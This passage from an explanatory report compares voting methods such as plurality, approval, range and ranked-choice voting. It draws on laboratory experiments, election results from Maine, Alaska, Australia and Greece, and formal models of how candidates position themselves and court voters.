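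In 1800, each presidential elector cast two equal votes, and the runner-up became vice president. All 73 Republican electors voted for both Jefferson and Burr, producing a tie that took the House of Representatives 36 ballots to break. The Federalists had avoided this risk by having one elector withhold a vote from their second candidate. In *"Burr's dilemma" flaw in Approval voting system*, range-voting advocates object that the name is misleading because Jefferson and Burr still finished ahead of everyone else. They are right that the Republicans did not lose to their opponents, but they accept that this could happen.

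### How people vote in the laboratory

In a laboratory, researchers can assign preferences to participants and check whether the ballots match those preferences. Blais, Laslier and colleagues ran 23 sessions with 734 people in France and Canada. In groups of 21 or 63, participants elected one of five candidates placed at 1, 6, 10, 14 and 19 on a line from 0 to 20. Each participant had a position on the line and received 20 euros or Canadian dollars minus the distance from that position to the winner. Every group used plurality voting and a two-round runoff. Six also used approval voting, and four used ranked-choice voting. The groups held four elections in a row under each method and saw the results after each election.

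The candidate at 10, the Condorcet winner, won 49% of the plurality elections, 54% of the two-round elections, 79% of the approval elections and none of the ranked-choice elections. The two extreme candidates never won.

Participants learned to vote strategically when the calculation was easy. Under plurality voting, participants with a single nearest candidate voted for that candidate about 69% of the time in the first election and 45% in the last. By then, the rule of voting for the nearer of the top two candidates correctly predicted 80% of votes. Under approval voting, the leading-candidate rule correctly predicted about 87% of decisions on whether to approve a candidate.

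Strategic voting was less common when it required people to look ahead. In the two-round elections, participants at positions 7 and 13 could expect to earn more by voting for the centrist than for the moderate closest to them, but 80% voted for the moderate. Under ranked-choice voting, voters' rankings contradicted their preferences in only about a tenth of the candidate pairs that the researchers checked. This mostly honest ranking defeated the centrist. In a group of 21, only three people were closest to the centrist, and two more were equally close to the centrist and a neighboring candidate. Once the extreme candidates were eliminated, their supporters' ballots went to the two moderates, and the centrist came last.

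Dellis and Kröger reached a less favorable conclusion about honesty in *How Do People Vote Under Instant Runoff Voting* (2024). They had 104 people in Quebec vote in groups with three computerized voters, whose ballots participants could see in advance. Participants earned $40 if their favorite won, $30 for their second choice, $20 for their third and, in races with four candidates, $10 for their last. They voted under ranked-choice voting and the Borda count, in which each ballot gives a candidate one point for every candidate ranked lower. The researchers chose six situations in which the participant's ballot could affect the result.

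| First attempts | Ranked-choice | Borda |
|---|---|---|
| Best possible ballot | 35.4% | 49.2% |
| Honest ranking | 20.0% | 18.6% |
| Top two candidates swapped | 38.5% | 28.0% |

The categories overlap, because an honest or swapped ranking was sometimes also the best ballot. Participants had trouble finding the best ranked-choice ballot, but most did not rank honestly instead. They more often moved their second choice above their favorite, the usual way to avoid wasting a vote under plurality. In one situation where an honest ranking was the only best ballot under both methods, 54.8% chose it under Borda but 22.1% under ranked-choice voting. Participants probably cast many of the best ranked-choice ballots by luck, since they cast the same rankings almost as often when they were not best.

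The two experiments disagree less than they seem to. Blais and colleagues measured the share of candidate pairs that each voter ranked honestly, and a ranking of five candidates contains ten pairs. Swapping one neighboring pair therefore leaves a ballot 90% honest by their measure but makes it dishonest by Dellis and Kröger's. Dellis and Kröger point out that participants in the earlier study reversed about one pair on average. Their own setup differed from a real election, where voters can't see everyone else's ballots and almost never decide the result alone, so they have less reason to look for a strategic ranking.

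Some laboratory evidence suggests that people can overcome Nagel's Burr dilemma. Bouton, Castanheira and Llorente-Saguer (2013) tested a majority divided between two candidates because its members had different information about which was better. Participants voted strategically, and approval voting outperformed plurality voting. But these voters wanted the same result and only lacked information, while the dilemma involves rivals whose supporters want different winners. An earlier experiment by Robert Forsythe and colleagues, described by Blais and colleagues, is closer to that case. The majority was split between two candidates, and the minority's candidate lost more often under approval voting than under plurality.

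### What happens to the centrist if voters mark only one candidate

If every voter approves only one candidate, approval voting becomes plurality voting. Range voting does too if everyone gives one candidate the top score and the others 0. Right would win the 100-voter example in both cases. Ranked-choice voting would also elect Right if nobody ranked a second candidate, but voters have no strategic reason to rank only one.

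A centrist can win despite a good deal of bullet voting, since approval from 17 of the 76 partisans can be enough to elect Center. Partisans whose own candidate is likely to lose have the most reason to approve Center. Suppose Left has a 0.6 chance of winning, and Right and Center have 0.2 each. For a Right supporter who values Right at 10, Center at 6 and Left at 0, the expected value of the election is 3.2. Center is worth more than that to her, so she should approve Center. If all 40 Right supporters do so, Center has at least 64 approvals, and Left can have no more than 52. In Fargo and St. Louis, voters marked more than one candidate on average.

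Polarization can make partisans more or less likely to approve a centrist. When Left and Right each have a 0.4 chance of winning, a partisan should approve Center only if they value Center above the midpoint between their own candidate and the opposing one. Voters who fear the other party but can tolerate a moderate will rate Center above that midpoint and help elect a compromise candidate. Voters who see the moderate as hardly better than the opposing candidate will cast bullet votes, approving only their own candidate, and approval voting will do little to help centrists.

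## What changes for minor parties

To weaken the two large parties, a minor party has to run candidates, attract votes, influence who wins and eventually win seats of its own. A new voting method can help with one of these steps but not the next. Independent candidates face most of the same obstacles, and election statistics often group them with minor parties.

### Deciding to run

Under plurality voting, a candidate with no chance of winning may hurt the large party they prefer, so allies press them to stay out. *Electoral Rules and Electoral Coordination*, by the political scientist Gary Cox, describes this as a coordination problem. Plurality voting in single-seat districts gives like-minded groups strong reasons to agree on who runs and how to vote.

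Ranked-choice voting removes much of this pressure, because an eliminated candidate's ballots transfer to each voter's next remaining choice. Approval and range voting remove it only if the minor party's supporters also approve the large party's candidate or give that candidate a score.

Some evidence suggests that ranked-choice voting draws more candidates. *Candidates and Campaigns*, a research review by the Washington think tank New America, reports that the number of council candidates in Minneapolis almost doubled between 2005 and 2013, after the city adopted the system. Australia has used ranked-choice voting for its House of Representatives since 1919, and the Parliament of Australia's *2025 Australian Federal Election* counts 1,126 candidates for 150 seats, or more than seven per seat. Public funding also encourages Australians to run, since candidates who reach 4% of the vote receive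 money for each first-choice vote.

Minor parties face other barriers under any of these voting methods. They have to collect signatures, raise money and compete for talented candidates, most of whom would rather run as Democrats or Republicans. New America adds that most districts lean so heavily toward one party that second choices seldom matter. Three independents ran for Maine's two House seats in 2018, the first year of ranked-choice voting there, and none ran in 2020.

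A top-four primary can also keep minor-party candidates off the November ballot. In Alaska's U.S. House races, the Libertarian Chris Bye in 2022 and John Wayne Howe of the Alaskan Independence Party in 2024 both finished below fourth place in the primary. They advanced only because Republicans ahead of them withdrew.

### Winning votes

Duverger's law is a special case of a more general rule: in a district with M seats, strategic voting leaves at most M + 1 serious contenders. Cox (1997) discusses this rule in *Some concluding comments on strategic voting*, a chapter of his book *Making Votes Count*. Suppose five parties compete for three seats under proportional representation, with 30%, 25%, 18%, 16% and 11% of the vote. The two largest are sure of a seat each, and the parties at 18% and 16% compete for the last one. Supporters of the smallest party can affect that contest only by moving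 to one of those two. If they all move, four parties remain, one more than the number of seats. In a district with one seat, the same reasoning leaves two parties.

The rule sets a maximum, so a district may have fewer contenders. It also assumes voters know who is ahead and care more about the current election than about building a party for the next one. Cox warns that under other voting methods, strategic voting may not concentrate votes at all.

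A minor party can keep its supporters' votes under approval, ranked-choice and range voting, even when everyone knows it will lose, because voters can support both its candidate and a serious contender. Under plurality voting, they have to abandon the minor-party candidate to vote for the contender.

Strategic voting under plurality can also protect an established party that most of its own voters would like to replace. *A Theory of Voting Equilibria* (Myerson and Weber, 1993) studies situations in which voters' beliefs about who can win lead them to cast votes that confirm those beliefs. In its main example, 60% of voters like two similar candidates almost equally, with half preferring each, and the other 40% want a third candidate. Under plurality, the majority can unite behind whichever of the two similar candidates voters think is the contender, or it can stay split and lose.

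With different proportions, this can lock a party in. Suppose that of 100 voters, 10 prefer an old party, 50 prefer a new party with similar policies, and 40 prefer an opponent whom the other 60 dislike. Everyone at first believes the race is between the old party and the opponent, and voters adjust their ballots after each poll.

| | Old party | New party | Opponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plurality, every poll | 60 | 0 | 40 |
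| Approval, first poll | 60 | 50 | 40 |
| Approval, second poll | 10 | 50 | 40 |
| Approval, third poll | 10 | 60 | 40 |

Under plurality voting, the new party's supporters vote for the old party to stop the opponent. The new party gets no votes, so it appears unable to win. Under approval voting, the new party's supporters approve both parties, and the new party places second in the first poll. Its supporters then stop approving the old party, which has become their main rival. Once the old party falls to last place, its 10 remaining supporters approve the new party as well, and the new party wins. Strategic range voters would do the same by giving top and bottom scores. If voters ranked the parties honestly, ranked-choice voting would also elect the new party, by 60 to 40, after the old one was eliminated.

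Approval voting doesn't always let a new party overtake an old one. With Myerson and Weber's original proportions, the first poll would give the old party 60 approvals, the new party 30 and the opponent 40. The new party would still be in third place, so nobody would have a reason to change their ballot. Weber explains in a later essay that a near-tie among all three can also sustain itself. But unlike plurality voting, approval voting rules out a result in which the opponent is the only likely winner.

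Weber applies the same reasoning to a race with two extreme candidates and a moderate. If plurality voters believe that only the extreme candidates can win, they will ignore the moderate, even if most of them prefer the moderate to either extreme. The theory identifies which results can last, but it doesn't predict how often voters will arrive at each one.

Ranked-choice voting has not led to a large increase in minor-party votes in Maine, which began using it for Congress in 2018, or in Alaska, which began in 2022. The table gives the approximate percentage of first-choice votes (or of all votes, before the change) for U.S. House candidates outside the two major parties, excluding write-ins.

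| Year | Maine, 1st district | Maine, 2nd district | Alaska |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | 9 | 11 | 8 |
| 2016 | 0 | 0 | 13 |
| 2018 | 9 | 8 | 0 |
| 2020 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2022 | 0 | 7 | 2 |
| 2024 | 5 | 0 | 4 |

The average fell from 5% per race to just under 4% in Maine, and from 5% to 3% in Alaska. With so few races, these averages depend mostly on who ran, and every zero comes from a race with no such candidate on the ballot. Alaska's zeros for 2018 and 2020 also depend on counting Alyse Galvin as a Democrat, since she was an independent whom the Democrats nominated.

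Results for other offices are no more encouraging. Cynthia McClintock and Joseph Cerrone, in a study cited by New America, compared 12 competitive federal races in 2020. Maine's Senate race had the largest combined share for minor-party and independent candidates, at 6.6%, and the people they interviewed in Maine agreed that ranked-choice voting had opened up elections. But the leading independent, Lisa Savage, won about 5%, roughly what another independent had won in Maine's 2006 Senate race under plurality voting. In presidential elections, the vote outside the two major parties in Maine fell from about 7% in 2016 to 3% in 2020, much as it did nationally.

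Both states also elected independents before they adopted ranked-choice voting. Angus King won two terms as governor of Maine and then a Senate seat under plurality voting. Bill Walker became governor of Alaska in 2014 with 48% of the vote, but when he ran again in 2022, under ranked-choice voting, he took 21% and finished third.

### Influencing the result

A minor party that can't win under plurality voting has power mainly because it can take votes from a large party. The large party may adopt some of the minor party's policies to keep those votes.

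Under ranked-choice voting, a minor party can bargain over its supporters' second choices. At polling places, Australian parties hand out cards suggesting how to rank every candidate, and a large party may make concessions to be placed second on a smaller party's card. The Democratic Labor Party, which split from Labor in the 1950s, won 9% of the vote but no lower-house seats in 1958. Its advice to rank the conservative coalition above Labor still helped keep Labor out of office until 1972.

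Voters can ignore such advice, which limits what a party can offer in negotiations. More than four in five Green voters in Australia rank Labor above the conservatives, so Labor can expect most of those ballots without offering much in return. A minor party may have had more power over a larger party with similar views under plurality, when its voters could make that party lose the seat.

Transfers can also decide a race without any bargain between parties. In Maine's 2nd district in 2018, the Democrat Jared Golden trailed the Republican Bruce Poliquin by 45.6% to 46.3% in first choices. Golden won after officials eliminated two independents, who had 8.1% between them.

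Under approval voting, a minor party can urge its supporters to approve a large party too, or to withhold approval. But the published totals don't show how many of the large party's approvals came from those supporters, so the minor party has a harder time proving what it contributed. The same is true of range voting, but the minor party can also suggest a middling score for a large party that has offered only part of what the minor party wanted. Voters who follow that suggestion give up some of their influence over which large party wins.

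### Winning seats

Under ranked-choice voting, a candidate for a single seat still needs a majority of the ballots left in the count. Australia's House of Representatives shows how far minor parties can get under this rule. Voters must rank every candidate, so valid ballots never drop out, and the winner has a majority of all valid ballots against the last opponent. The two large groups are Labor and the Coalition, an alliance of the Liberal and National parties.

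| Election | First choices outside Labor and the Coalition | Seats outside Labor and the Coalition |
|---|---|---|
| 1975 | 4% | 0 of 127 |
| 1990 | 17% | 1 of 148 |
| 2007 | 15% | 2 of 150 |
| 2022 | 32% | 16 of 151 |
| 2025 | 34% | 13 of 150 |

The low share in 1975, after more than half a century of ranked ballots, suggests that the method allows a large minor-party vote without causing one. Even the recent totals have brought few seats. The Australian Electoral Commission's *First preferences by party* gives Labor 34.6% of first choices in 2025, about one point more than independents and minor parties combined, yet Labor won 94 seats. The Diplomat's *A Look Beyond Seats* (2025) explains that lower rankings tend to send votes back to the large parties and let them win majorities.

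A minor party wins more seats for its votes when its support is geographically concentrated. In Australia's 2025 House election, the Greens won 12.2% of first choices nationwide but only one seat, down from four in 2022 on nearly the same vote. Katter's Australian Party won a seat with 0.3%, and independents won ten. In the Senate, which uses a proportional form of ranked-choice voting, the Greens won 6 of the 40 seats up for election with a similar share of the vote.

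Lower rankings can help or hurt a challenger to the major parties. In Kooyong, a Melbourne district, the independent Monique Ryan trailed the Liberal treasurer, Josh Frydenberg, by about 40% to 43% in first choices in 2022, but won after ballots transferred to her from eliminated candidates. She was one of the "teal" independents, who took seven seats that UnHerd (2025) describes as former Coalition strongholds. In the neighboring district of Melbourne in 2025, the Greens' leader, Adam Bandt, led Labor by about 40% to 31% in first choices but lost after transfers. If people had marked the same first choices under plurality voting, Ryan would have lost and Bandt would have kept his seat.

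Minor parties have a larger presence in Britain, which uses plurality voting, than in Australia, which uses ranked-choice voting. In 2024, candidates outside the two largest parties won about 18% of the seats in the House of Commons, compared with 9% in Australia's lower house in 2025. Regional parties, such as those in Scotland and Northern Ireland, account for some of the difference. Still, the comparison makes it hard to attribute the growth of Australia's smaller parties to ranked-choice voting.

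Under approval and range voting, a party could win a seat even if it were the favorite of few voters, provided enough supporters of the large parties also approved it or gave it a high score. This would favor a minor party that both sides find acceptable. A party to the left of the Democrats or to the right of the Republicans would need support from voters of the nearer large party, who may see it as a rival.

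### Approval voting in Greece

Greece has the longest record of national elections with something like approval voting. Greek Ancestry's *Milestones in Greek Electoral History, pt. 1* (2023) describes the method, which the country introduced in 1864 because many voters could not read. Each candidate had a box divided into a white "yes" side and a black "no" side. The voter reached into a tube, where nobody could see, and dropped a lead ball into one side or the other. *Modern Greeks Vote*, a New York Evening Sun article from the period, notes that voters could support more than one candidate. Greece switched to paper ballots after 1923.

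The Greek parliament at first contained several groups, most of them politicians' personal followings. Wikipedia's *1875 Greek parliamentary election* lists blocs of 80, 30, 25 and 25 among 190 members, so the two largest held 58% of the seats. By 1885, the followers of Theodoros Deligiannis and Charilaos Trikoupis held 170 and 40 of the 245 seats, 86% between them, according to Wikipedia's *1885 Greek parliamentary election*. The two men alternated in power through five elections, the last in 1895. Karatziouvalis's 2021 thesis, *Οι πέντε εκλογικές αναμετρήσεις που καθιέρωσαν τον δικομματισμό* ("The five elections that established two-party politics"), recounts these contests.

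Historians connect the change to an 1875 reform rather than to the ballot. Until then, King George I could appoint a prime minister who had only a small following. Trikoupis persuaded him to accept that a government needed the confidence of parliament, which gave politicians good reason to form blocs large enough to govern, and approval voting did not prevent this.

Smith (2015), the range-voting advocate, accepts in *Approval voting elected the Greek parliament 1864-1926* that Greece went through a two-party period but stresses that it ended. In 1910, Eleftherios Venizelos's new Liberal Party won a landslide, which Smith considers inconceivable for a new party in the United States. The approval ballot may have made this easier, but other events may also have contributed. Hatzis's *A Political History of Modern Greece (1821-2018)* describes a national bankruptcy in 1893, a lost war in 1897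 and a military coup in 1909, whose leaders then offered Venizelos the political leadership.

Greece may not be a test of single-seat approval voting. Smith believes each district elected one member, but Colomer, in *On the Origins of Electoral Systems and Political Parties*, lists Greece as using multi-member districts from 1844 to 1923. Where voters can support as many candidates as there are seats, an organized majority can back its whole slate and take every seat. Colomer argues that such elections encouraged politicians to form parties.

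### The dispute over two-party dominance

Many advocates of approval and range voting claim that ranked-choice voting preserves two-party dominance and that their own methods would end it. The first claim has some support from Australia, where minor parties won hardly any lower-house seats for most of a century under ranked-choice voting. Advocates also argue that ranked-choice voting protects a minor party's supporters only while the party is small.

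Suppose the Greens have 30 first choices out of 100, Labor has 28 and a conservative party has 42. Officials eliminate Labor, and if nine of its voters prefer the conservatives to the Greens, the conservatives win 51 to 49. Had two Green voters ranked Labor first, officials would have eliminated the Greens instead, and Labor would have won 58 to 42 if all the Greens' supporters preferred it to the conservatives. As the Greens approach second place, their voters again have a reason to rank another party first. But the Greens may grow past this point and win, as independents in Australia have done.

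There is very little evidence that approval or range voting would end two-party dominance. No country elects its national legislature by either method in single-seat districts. Fargo and St. Louis used approval voting in nonpartisan city elections, which provide no evidence about the number of parties. The remaining evidence is from Greece, which Smith himself calls a single data point, and where two parties dominated for a decade. Theory doesn't settle the matter either. In the example based on Myerson and Weber's work, approval voting lets the new party replace the old one, but the next race is still between two parties.

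### Proportional representation and fusion

Some reformers have turned to other remedies because they doubt all the single-seat methods. Lee Drutman, a political scientist at New America, used to promote ranked-choice voting. In 2023 he wrote that he had become less hopeful about its use in single-seat elections, and he now favors proportional representation and fusion voting.

Fusion lets several parties nominate the same candidate. The candidate appears on the ballot once for each party, and officials add the votes together. If a Democrat gets 42 votes on the Democratic line and 9 on a minor party's line, the Democrat beats a Republican with 49. The minor party avoids being a spoiler, and the count shows how many votes it contributed, which gives it more leverage when the Democrats next choose a candidate. The winner is usually a Democrat or a Republican, so a minor party is more likely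 to gain influence than seats. New York and Connecticut allow fusion, but most states prohibit it, and the Supreme Court upheld such bans in 1997. States could repeal them without a change in federal law.

Proportional representation makes it easier for minor parties to win seats. Protect Democracy's *Polarization, extremism, and proportional representation* argues that more seats per district leave room for more parties, which can then form different coalitions on different issues instead of dividing into two permanent camps. By Cox's rule, a five-seat district can support up to six serious parties. Under the proportional form of ranked-choice voting, a party is sure of a seat in such a district if just over a sixth of voters rank its candidates ahead of all others.

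States can't adopt proportional representation for the U.S. House on their own, because a 1967 federal law requires every state with more than one representative to elect them from single-seat districts. Congress could repeal that law without amending the Constitution, and the proposed Fair Representation Act would do so. Even after a repeal, proportional representation could do little for minor parties in Maine, which has two representatives, or in Alaska and the five other states that have only one, unless Congress also enlarged the House.

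## Which voters candidates try to please

The examples so far have kept the candidates' positions fixed, but real candidates choose what to promise and whom to visit. The voting method affects which additional supporters help them most. In a two-candidate race, both candidates have reason to appeal to the median voter, but with three or more candidates, the best position depends on the voting method.

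### How many voters candidates can ignore

In papers published between 1985 and 1990, Gary Cox compared how voting methods affect which voters candidates try to please. *Theoretical comparisons of electoral systems* (Myerson, 1999) explains the main result with a simplified version in which candidates can take only two positions, Left and Right. The number of candidates is fixed, and each cares only about winning. Voters think every candidate has the same chance of winning, so they vote honestly, and they treat candidates with the same position alike.

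Suppose five candidates all choose Right, although 24% of voters prefer Left. Under plurality voting, a candidate who switches to Left wins with 24%, because the other four split the remaining 76% and get 19% each. The switch would fail if Left voters made up less than 20% of the electorate, so all five candidates can safely ignore a group of up to 20%. Under approval voting, the switcher still gets 24%, but Right voters can approve all four of the other candidates, giving each of them 76%. Switching to Left wins only if most voters prefer Left.

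Cox's threshold is the largest share of voters whose preferred position every candidate can ignore without any candidate having a reason to switch to it. For comparison, the table also includes the Borda count and a ballot on which each voter marks one candidate to vote against.

| Method | 3 candidates | 5 candidates | 10 candidates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plurality | 33% | 20% | 10% |
| Approval | 50% | 50% | 50% |
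| Borda | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| One vote against | 67% | 80% | 90% |

When the threshold is low, a candidate can win by pleasing a small group, so candidates spread out. Plurality has this effect because only first choices count, and the effect grows as more candidates run. A threshold above 50% is also a problem, since every candidate could then ignore a majority. Under approval voting, the threshold stays at 50% however many candidates run. The same is true of range voting in this simplified case, where voters would give the top score to every candidate on their side and 0 to the rest. *Electoral Competition under Best-Worst Voting Rules* (2016) extends Cox's work to ballots with one vote for a candidate and one against, and finds that all platforms converge at the median when the two votes count equally.

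Myerson also applies the threshold to public spending. Suppose the winner can either hand out a budget of 1 euro per voter or spend it on a public good worth 4 euros to each voter. If four of five candidates promise the public good, the fifth can win a plurality election by promising 4.50 euros each to 22% of voters. Under approval voting, the fifth candidate would need more than half the voters and would have less than 2 euros to offer each of them, so the public good is the better promise.

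These results depend on voters believing that every candidate has the same chance. In Weber's plurality race between two extremists and a moderate whom voters ignore, the extremists also have reason to stay where they are. If one moves toward the center, that candidate's supporters may see this as a betrayal and expect one another to switch to the moderate, in which case the extremist loses by moving.

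For approval voting, the conclusion holds without that assumption. Cox argued in 1985 that in a three-candidate approval race, at least one candidate will take the median position and can expect to win. Myerson and Weber later extended this to any number of candidates, assuming voters' beliefs about who is ahead match the results.

Cox (1990), in *Centripetal and Centrifugal Incentives in Electoral Systems*, found that candidates move toward the center when voters have more votes and when the rules require them to use every vote. Approval voting gives voters more votes but lets them leave some unused, so its effect on candidates depends on whether voters use the extra ones.

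### Where candidates stand under ranked-choice voting

The formula behind Cox's threshold applies to methods that add up points, so it doesn't cover ranked-choice voting. *Politics Transformed?* (Buisseret and Prato 2022) summarizes two earlier models of ranked-choice voting. In Steven Callander's 2005 model, candidates may all settle at the median but may also settle far apart. In the 2017 model by Arnaud Dellis and colleagues, they cannot settle as far apart as under plurality.

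Both findings are easier to see with 100 voters spread evenly along a line from 0 to 100, with the median at 50. Suppose three candidates all stand at 50, and one moves to 48. The mover gets 49 first choices, and the other two share 51. Under plurality voting the mover wins, so the three candidates won't all stay at the median. Under ranked-choice voting, officials eliminate one of the two candidates at 50 and transfer those ballots to the other, who beats the mover 51 to 49, so no candidate gains by leaving the center.

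Now suppose that two candidates stand at 20 and 80, and a third enters at 35. The first choices are 27.5 for the candidate at 20, 30 for the newcomer and 42.5 for the candidate at 80. Under plurality voting, the candidate at 80 wins. A newcomer anywhere else between the two would also lose, because the newcomer would still get 30 and at least one rival would get 35 or more. Under ranked-choice voting, the candidate at 20 drops out and the newcomer wins 57.5 to 42.5. In this electorate, two candidates placed evenly around the median can stand up to about 67 points apart under plurality voting without losing to a challenger between them, but only 50 points apart under ranked-choice voting.

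The successful challenger in this example stands to one side of the exact center. At 50, the challenger would have 30 first choices to the others' 35 each and would lose to a center squeeze. Candidates who anticipate this have reason to avoid the exact center. *Candidate Incentive Distributions* (Ogren, 2023) describes a supporting study by Robinette from the same year. Robinette placed voters on a single line and trained a neural network to predict a candidate's chance of winning from any position, given where the others stood. Candidates who used these predictions avoided the exact center under ranked-choice voting and converged on it under Condorcet methods.

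### How much each voter matters

Ogren's simulation measures which voters a candidate has most reason to please. He starts with a candidate, B, who is trying to win over two voters. One ranks the candidates A, B, C and might move B above A. The other ranks them C, A, B and might move B above A, but would still rank C first.

Under plurality voting, candidate B gains nothing by becoming the second choice of a C supporter. Under ranked-choice voting, that voter helps B if C is eliminated and B faces A in the last round. Winning over an A supporter helps B more, because a first-choice vote also helps B reach that round. Under a Condorcet method, the two voters help B equally, because each adds a vote for B in the comparison with A.

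To measure this across many elections, Ogren generated electorates of 72 voters with opinions on several issues, usually with five candidates. Taking one candidate at a time, he sorted the voters from most opposed to most supportive and divided them into 24 groups of three. He then slightly raised or lowered one group's opinion of the candidate, generated new ballots for those voters, and recounted. The change was enough to move a candidate up an average of 0.17 places on a ranked ballot. He repeated the whole process 250,000 times for the main results.

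A group's pull depends on how often a change in its opinion changes whether the candidate wins. Ogren scaled the results so that the average voter has a pull of 1. A voter with a pull of 0.1 is worth a tenth as much effort as the average voter.

When everyone votes honestly in a five-candidate race, the voters most opposed to a candidate have a pull of almost 0 under plurality voting, 0.31 under ranked-choice voting and 0.64 under minimax, the Condorcet method tested. Ranked-choice voting gives candidates some reason not to alienate their opponents' supporters, but only about half as much as minimax does. Under ranked-choice voting, these voters usually help a candidate only in the final round, when they are choosing the finalist they dislike less.

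Ogren also calculated how unevenly each method spreads candidates' incentive to please different groups of voters. The score reflects how much of that incentive would have to move between groups, and how far, to make every voter count equally. A score of 0 means equality, and a method that rewarded candidates only for appealing to their strongest supporters would score about 0.5.

| Method | 3 candidates | 10 candidates |
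|---|---|---|
| Plurality | 0.178 | 0.287 |
| Ranked-choice | 0.114 | 0.172 |
| STAR | 0.080 | 0.028 |

Candidates' incentives to please different voters under ranked-choice voting are closer to those under STAR than under plurality when there are three candidates, but closer to those under plurality when there are ten, because a candidate needs first-choice votes to survive the additional rounds. Under STAR, the incentives become more even across voters as the field grows. Reforms that attract more candidates would therefore make a candidate's base more important under ranked-choice voting.

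Under approval voting, candidates have the most reason to court voters who are lukewarm about them, since a small change of opinion can decide whether those voters approve. They have less reason to court strong supporters and opponents, but still some, because a voter who comes to like one candidate more is less inclined to approve others. If every voter approves only one candidate, the incentives are the same as under plurality voting. A runoff between the two candidates with the most approvals, as in St. Louis, gives candidates more reason to court voters who dislike them, because those voters may still prefer them to the other finalist.

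The differences between methods shrink when voters consider who can win. Voters opposed to a candidate then have much more influence under plurality and ranked-choice voting, though still less than under the other methods. Bullet voting, or marking only one candidate, also makes influence less even under the other methods, but it would have to be very common to reverse the ranking. Even if nearly half of voters cast bullet votes under STAR, minimax or approval voting with a runoff, influence would still be more even than under ranked-choice voting with no bullet votes.

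Ranked-choice voting does worse when voters differ only along a left-right line. The final round is then usually between a candidate on the left and one on the right, and neither can win over voters on the far side of the other. The pull of the most opposed quarter of voters falls well below 0.1, while voters near the center gain influence. If American politics is mostly a contest between left and right, this version may describe it better than the main one.

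Ogren expects ranked-choice voting to have modest effects in the United States. He cites Lee Drutman's finding that many Americans who call themselves moderate or independent hold more extreme views than partisans do. A voter who feels lukewarm about a candidate may therefore not be near the political center, and trying to please that voter may not make the candidate more moderate. This also weakens the case for approval voting, which gives candidates the strongest incentive to please lukewarm voters. Ogren is more hopeful about Alaska, where other researchers have found more voters with genuinely moderate views.

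In Ogren's simulation of proportional ranked-choice voting, with 20 candidates for four seats, the most opposed voters have a pull of only 0.03. A candidate who needs about a fifth of the vote has little reason to appeal to anyone but likely supporters. Advocates of proportional representation rely instead on bargaining between parties after the election, which this simulation does not measure.

### How approval voting could elect a polarizing candidate

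Barbaro (2024), in *Electoral Methods and Political Polarization*, is less optimistic about approval voting than Cox or Ogren. His model has three candidates and an already divided electorate. One large group, the supporters, ranks a polarizing candidate first, and another, the despisers, ranks that candidate last. A third group, the moderates, is smaller than either, but neither large group is a majority. Each group has a different order of preference, and everyone votes honestly.

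These conditions allow eight combinations of rankings, if combinations that differ only by swapping the names of the other two candidates are counted as one. Ranked-choice voting keeps polarizing candidates from winning in two of the eight. Condorcet methods do so in four, and in a fifth the result depends on the sizes of the groups. In the remaining three, a majority ranks a polarizing candidate first, so a Condorcet method has to elect that candidate. Ranked-choice voting does worse mainly because of the center squeeze.

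For approval voting, Barbaro also has to decide how many candidates each voter approves. If everyone approves one candidate, polarizing candidates often win, as under plurality. If everyone approves two of the three, a polarizing candidate always loses. His discouraging result comes from letting the groups differ. Suppose 100 voters have these preferences:

| Group | Voters | Ranking | Approves |
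|---|---|---|---|
| Supporters | 42 | A, B, C | A |
| Despisers | 35 | B, C, A | B |
| Moderates | 23 | B, A, C | B and A |

Under plurality voting, B beats A, the polarizing candidate, 58 to 42. Under approval voting, A wins with 65 approvals to B's 58, even though a majority likes B best and nobody ranks B last. Approval voting helps A more than plurality does here because the two large groups approve only their favorites, while the moderates approve a second candidate.

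The moderates' own votes cause this result. They prefer B, and if they knew that A and B were the leading candidates, they would have good reason to approve only B. Barbaro acknowledges this and warns against exaggerating the finding. He adds that his model does not reproduce the moderating effect other researchers have observed with approval voting.

Ogren's more favorable result also depends on an assumption about how many candidates people approve. On a scale where a voter's favorite is worth 1 and the average candidate 0, his honest voters approve every candidate worth at least 0.4. He chose that cutoff because it served voters about as well as any other. These voters approve two candidates when they like both and only one when the rest are much worse. Barbaro shows what can go wrong if each group of voters has a different approval habit, but doesn't estimate how often that happens.

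In *Elect the Lowest Common Denominator?*, Brams (1988) considers a case more favorable to approval voting, in which several moderates would split the centrist vote under plurality. Centrist voters' extra approvals go to other moderates and help keep an extremist out, whereas in Barbaro's example they go to the polarizing candidate.

### When ranked-choice voting rewards courting the base

Buisseret and Prato challenge the claim that ranked-choice voting encourages candidates to appeal to everyone. In their model, candidate C has the largest group of loyal supporters, but a majority of voters prefer both A and B to C. A has a larger base than B, and moderates may favor either A or B. A and B each choose whether to excite their base or appeal to moderates. People stay home if they don't like any candidate enough, and they rank a second candidate only if they like that one enough too.

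A simplified example with 1,000 voters shows how this can work against moderation. Candidate A's base has 260 voters, B's has 60 and C's has 400. The other 280 voters are moderates. C gets 360 votes whatever A and B do. Turnout is normally 80% in A's and B's bases and 50% among moderates, but a group's turnout rises by ten percentage points when its preferred candidate courts it.

Under plurality voting, A must beat C's 360 votes and can't do so without the moderates. If A courts them and wins them over, A gets 376 votes, 208 from the base and 168 from moderates. If A courts the base instead, A is less likely to win over the moderates.

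Under ranked-choice voting, A must first avoid finishing behind B. Suppose B courts the moderates and wins them all, for a total of 216 first choices. If A has also courted the moderates, A has only 208 and is eliminated. If A has courted the base instead, A has 234 and stays in the race. Officials then eliminate B, and A beats C if at least 127 of B's 216 voters ranked A second. A can win without the moderates' first choices because many of their ballots will transfer to A once B is eliminated. Buisseret and Prato (2023) conclude in *Politics Transformed?* that the chance to win second choices can itself make a narrow campaign more attractive.

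This happens when A's base is much larger than B's, when partisans are strongly attached to their candidate, and when other voters are less engaged. If B's base is large enough, A can't outlast B without competing for the moderates, and ranked-choice voting gives A more reason to moderate than plurality does. B, the weaker of the two, never has less reason to moderate under ranked-choice voting than under plurality, because B needs first-choice votes from moderates and second-choice votes from A's supporters.

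The model therefore predicts that ranked-choice voting will moderate some candidates and not others. This prediction is relevant to the United States, where many voters have strong party loyalties and turnout is often low. But the model assumes that C never changes position and that voters never rank strategically, and it doesn't estimate how many real elections meet its conditions. Buisseret and Prato (2023) add in *Electoral Competition, Turnout, and Ranked Choice Voting* that ranked-choice voting may make it more likely that a candidate who would lose every two-person race wins. Truncated ballots make this possible, as they did in the 100-voter example.

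### Donors, activists and primaries

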